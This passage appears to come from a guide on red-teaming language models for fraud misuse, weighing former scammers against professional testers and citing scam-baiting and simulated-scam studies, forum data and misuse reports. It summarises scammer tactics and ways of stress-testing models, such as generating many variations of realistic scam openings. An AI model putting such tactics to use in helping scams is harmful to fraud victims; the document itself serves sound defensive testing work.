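Researchers have noticed shared habits among red teamers. *STAR* (2024) warned that testers who explore freely may drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) mentions testers with limited time who kept probing one area because it readily produced harmful answers. Professionals may also learn from similar material. Academics helped to produce 73 of the 107 red-teaming datasets and code repositories identified in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*.

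Identical instructions make this problem worse because they lead everyone to look in the same places. The trial still needs them for a fair comparison, so 60 is probably a minimum. The estimate can also be too high. If the former offenders only hold long conversations and the professionals only try technical tricks, the two groups might find just four of the same failures, and the estimate would rise to 180. Neither estimate includes failures that no one in either group could find, such as those in a language nobody on the team speaks.

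### Scammers' conduct without the interview

Some of what a former offender can tell a red team is already available from other sources, so the team should check those sources before paying a former offender for it. The team can also use them to test claims that it can't test in an interview.

The most detailed recent source is *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California San Diego. The researchers built CHATTERBOX, a system that used a language model to play 37 invented people on social media and waited for scammers to contact them. Over seven weeks in 2025, 4,725 scam accounts made contact, and the system talked with 568 of them. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over about eight days, and the longest lasted 46 days.

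Transcripts like these show what scammers wrote and when, details that people remember poorly. In 63% of the conversations, the scammer asked to move to another app. Cryptocurrency addresses and payment accounts typically appeared only after about 70 messages, and most conversations never got that far. Some scammers warned their targets about other scammers, perhaps to seem trustworthy. Many asked whether they were talking to a real person.

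A team could use such transcripts to check the former scammer's claim that he studied each victim for a week before writing. In one case, a scammer sent updates about the Baltimore Ravens to a persona who was from Baltimore and liked baseball. Spokoyny and colleagues give this as an example of close personalisation, but the Ravens play American football. One message can't refute the former scammer's account of his own work, but it is a reason to ask what his week of study involved.

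CHATTERBOX can't explain why a scammer stopped replying. He may have suspected a trap, found a richer target or lost his job, and only someone who has worked as a scammer can say how scammers usually decide when to stop replying. The study also covers only English and doesn't measure whether any approach obtained money.

Scam-baiters, who pretend to fall for scams, have produced transcripts for years, often as entertainment. Spokoyny and colleagues point out that research based on scam-baiting videos mostly covers short scams, because those fit into a video. Randomised scam-baiting is more informative. CHATTERBOX can have a persona raise an obstacle, such as not owning an Android phone, or mention a neighbour who got rich from cryptocurrency. If researchers randomly chose which scammers heard about the neighbour, they could measure how much sooner those scammers mentioned an investment. An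 interview can't establish cause like this. But this experiment can only show what influences scammers. Because the victim isn't real, it can't test a former offender's claim that offering to call everything off makes a hesitant victim pay.

Simulations can have a model play the scammer as well, which allows far more conversations. For *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used eight models to generate 18,648 conversations in English and Chinese. The scam succeeded in about 5% of conversations, and more than a fifth broke down, for example because a model refused to continue. The researchers chose models that were willing to play the parts, so the results don't describe models in general.

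Simulation can run the same scam repeatedly with one detail changed, which no interviewee can do from memory. But Yuan and colleagues stopped every conversation after ten turns, and the real scammers who talked to CHATTERBOX usually took much longer to mention payment. A former romance scammer could probably have told Yuan and colleagues that ten turns was too short for that kind of fraud. The simulated scammers also relied heavily on urgency, while Spokoyny and colleagues found urgency or scarcity in under 7% of their conversations. Spokoyny and colleagues had deliberately left out urgent scams such as fake tax debts, which explains some of the difference.

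Posts on criminal forums, where people trade stolen data, tools and advice, are dated and were written without an interviewer's influence. Studies of these posts can track when a product appears, what it costs and what buyers complain about, whereas a former offender is unlikely to know prices across a whole market. But many posts are advertisements, and a tool with hundreds of mentions may have few users. Someone who bought the tool can say whether it worked, and what they did when it didn't.

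AI companies' misuse reports can include requests that a former offender might be embarrassed to admit, though they cover only scammers the company noticed. A company can use its own records to check whether the requests its advisers invent are realistic. It can mix the invented requests with real ones, remove identifying details and ask fraud investigators to tell them apart. If the investigators can do so easily, the advisers may be out of date or performing for the team. Advisers can also supply what the records leave out, such as why a scammer would want an apparently innocent translation.

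### Results that should end the arrangement

A team should write down its reasons for stopping before the trial starts, because by the end it will probably have come to like its advisers or to distrust them. It should stop using former offenders as testers in any of these cases:

- **A second group of professionals adds more for the money.** Suppose the former offenders in the overlap example cost $36,000 and found 12 failures that the professionals had missed, or $3,000 for each new failure. If a second group of professionals costs $30,000 and adds six, each costs $5,000 and the former offenders are the better buy. If that group adds 15, each costs $2,000 and the team should hire professionals.
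- **Lay people do as well.** They need less vetting, and paying them raises no questions about profiting from crime.
- **Professionals with interview notes do as well.** The team can then keep interviewing former offenders but stop employing them to test models. If an AI persona built from the same notes does as well, it may not need the extra professionals either.
- **The extra failures are trivial or unrealistic.** Twelve new failures with a severity of 1 may be worth less than a single 4.
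- **The answers have stopped changing.** If two rounds of interviews add nothing to the crime script that the team couldn't have found in transcripts, forums or its own abuse records, it should look for someone with more recent experience or stop.
- **The work is harming someone.** An adviser who feels drawn back to fraud, or whose distress lasts beyond the session, should stop testing at once, whatever the numbers say.

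Finding nothing new in a few sessions isn't a good enough reason to stop looking for a rare failure. If a model fails in 1% of independent attempts, a team needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, by Kaur's calculation. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 3,000. Former fraudsters won't type that many conversations, so the team could ask them to write 20 realistic openings and have a model produce and run the variations.
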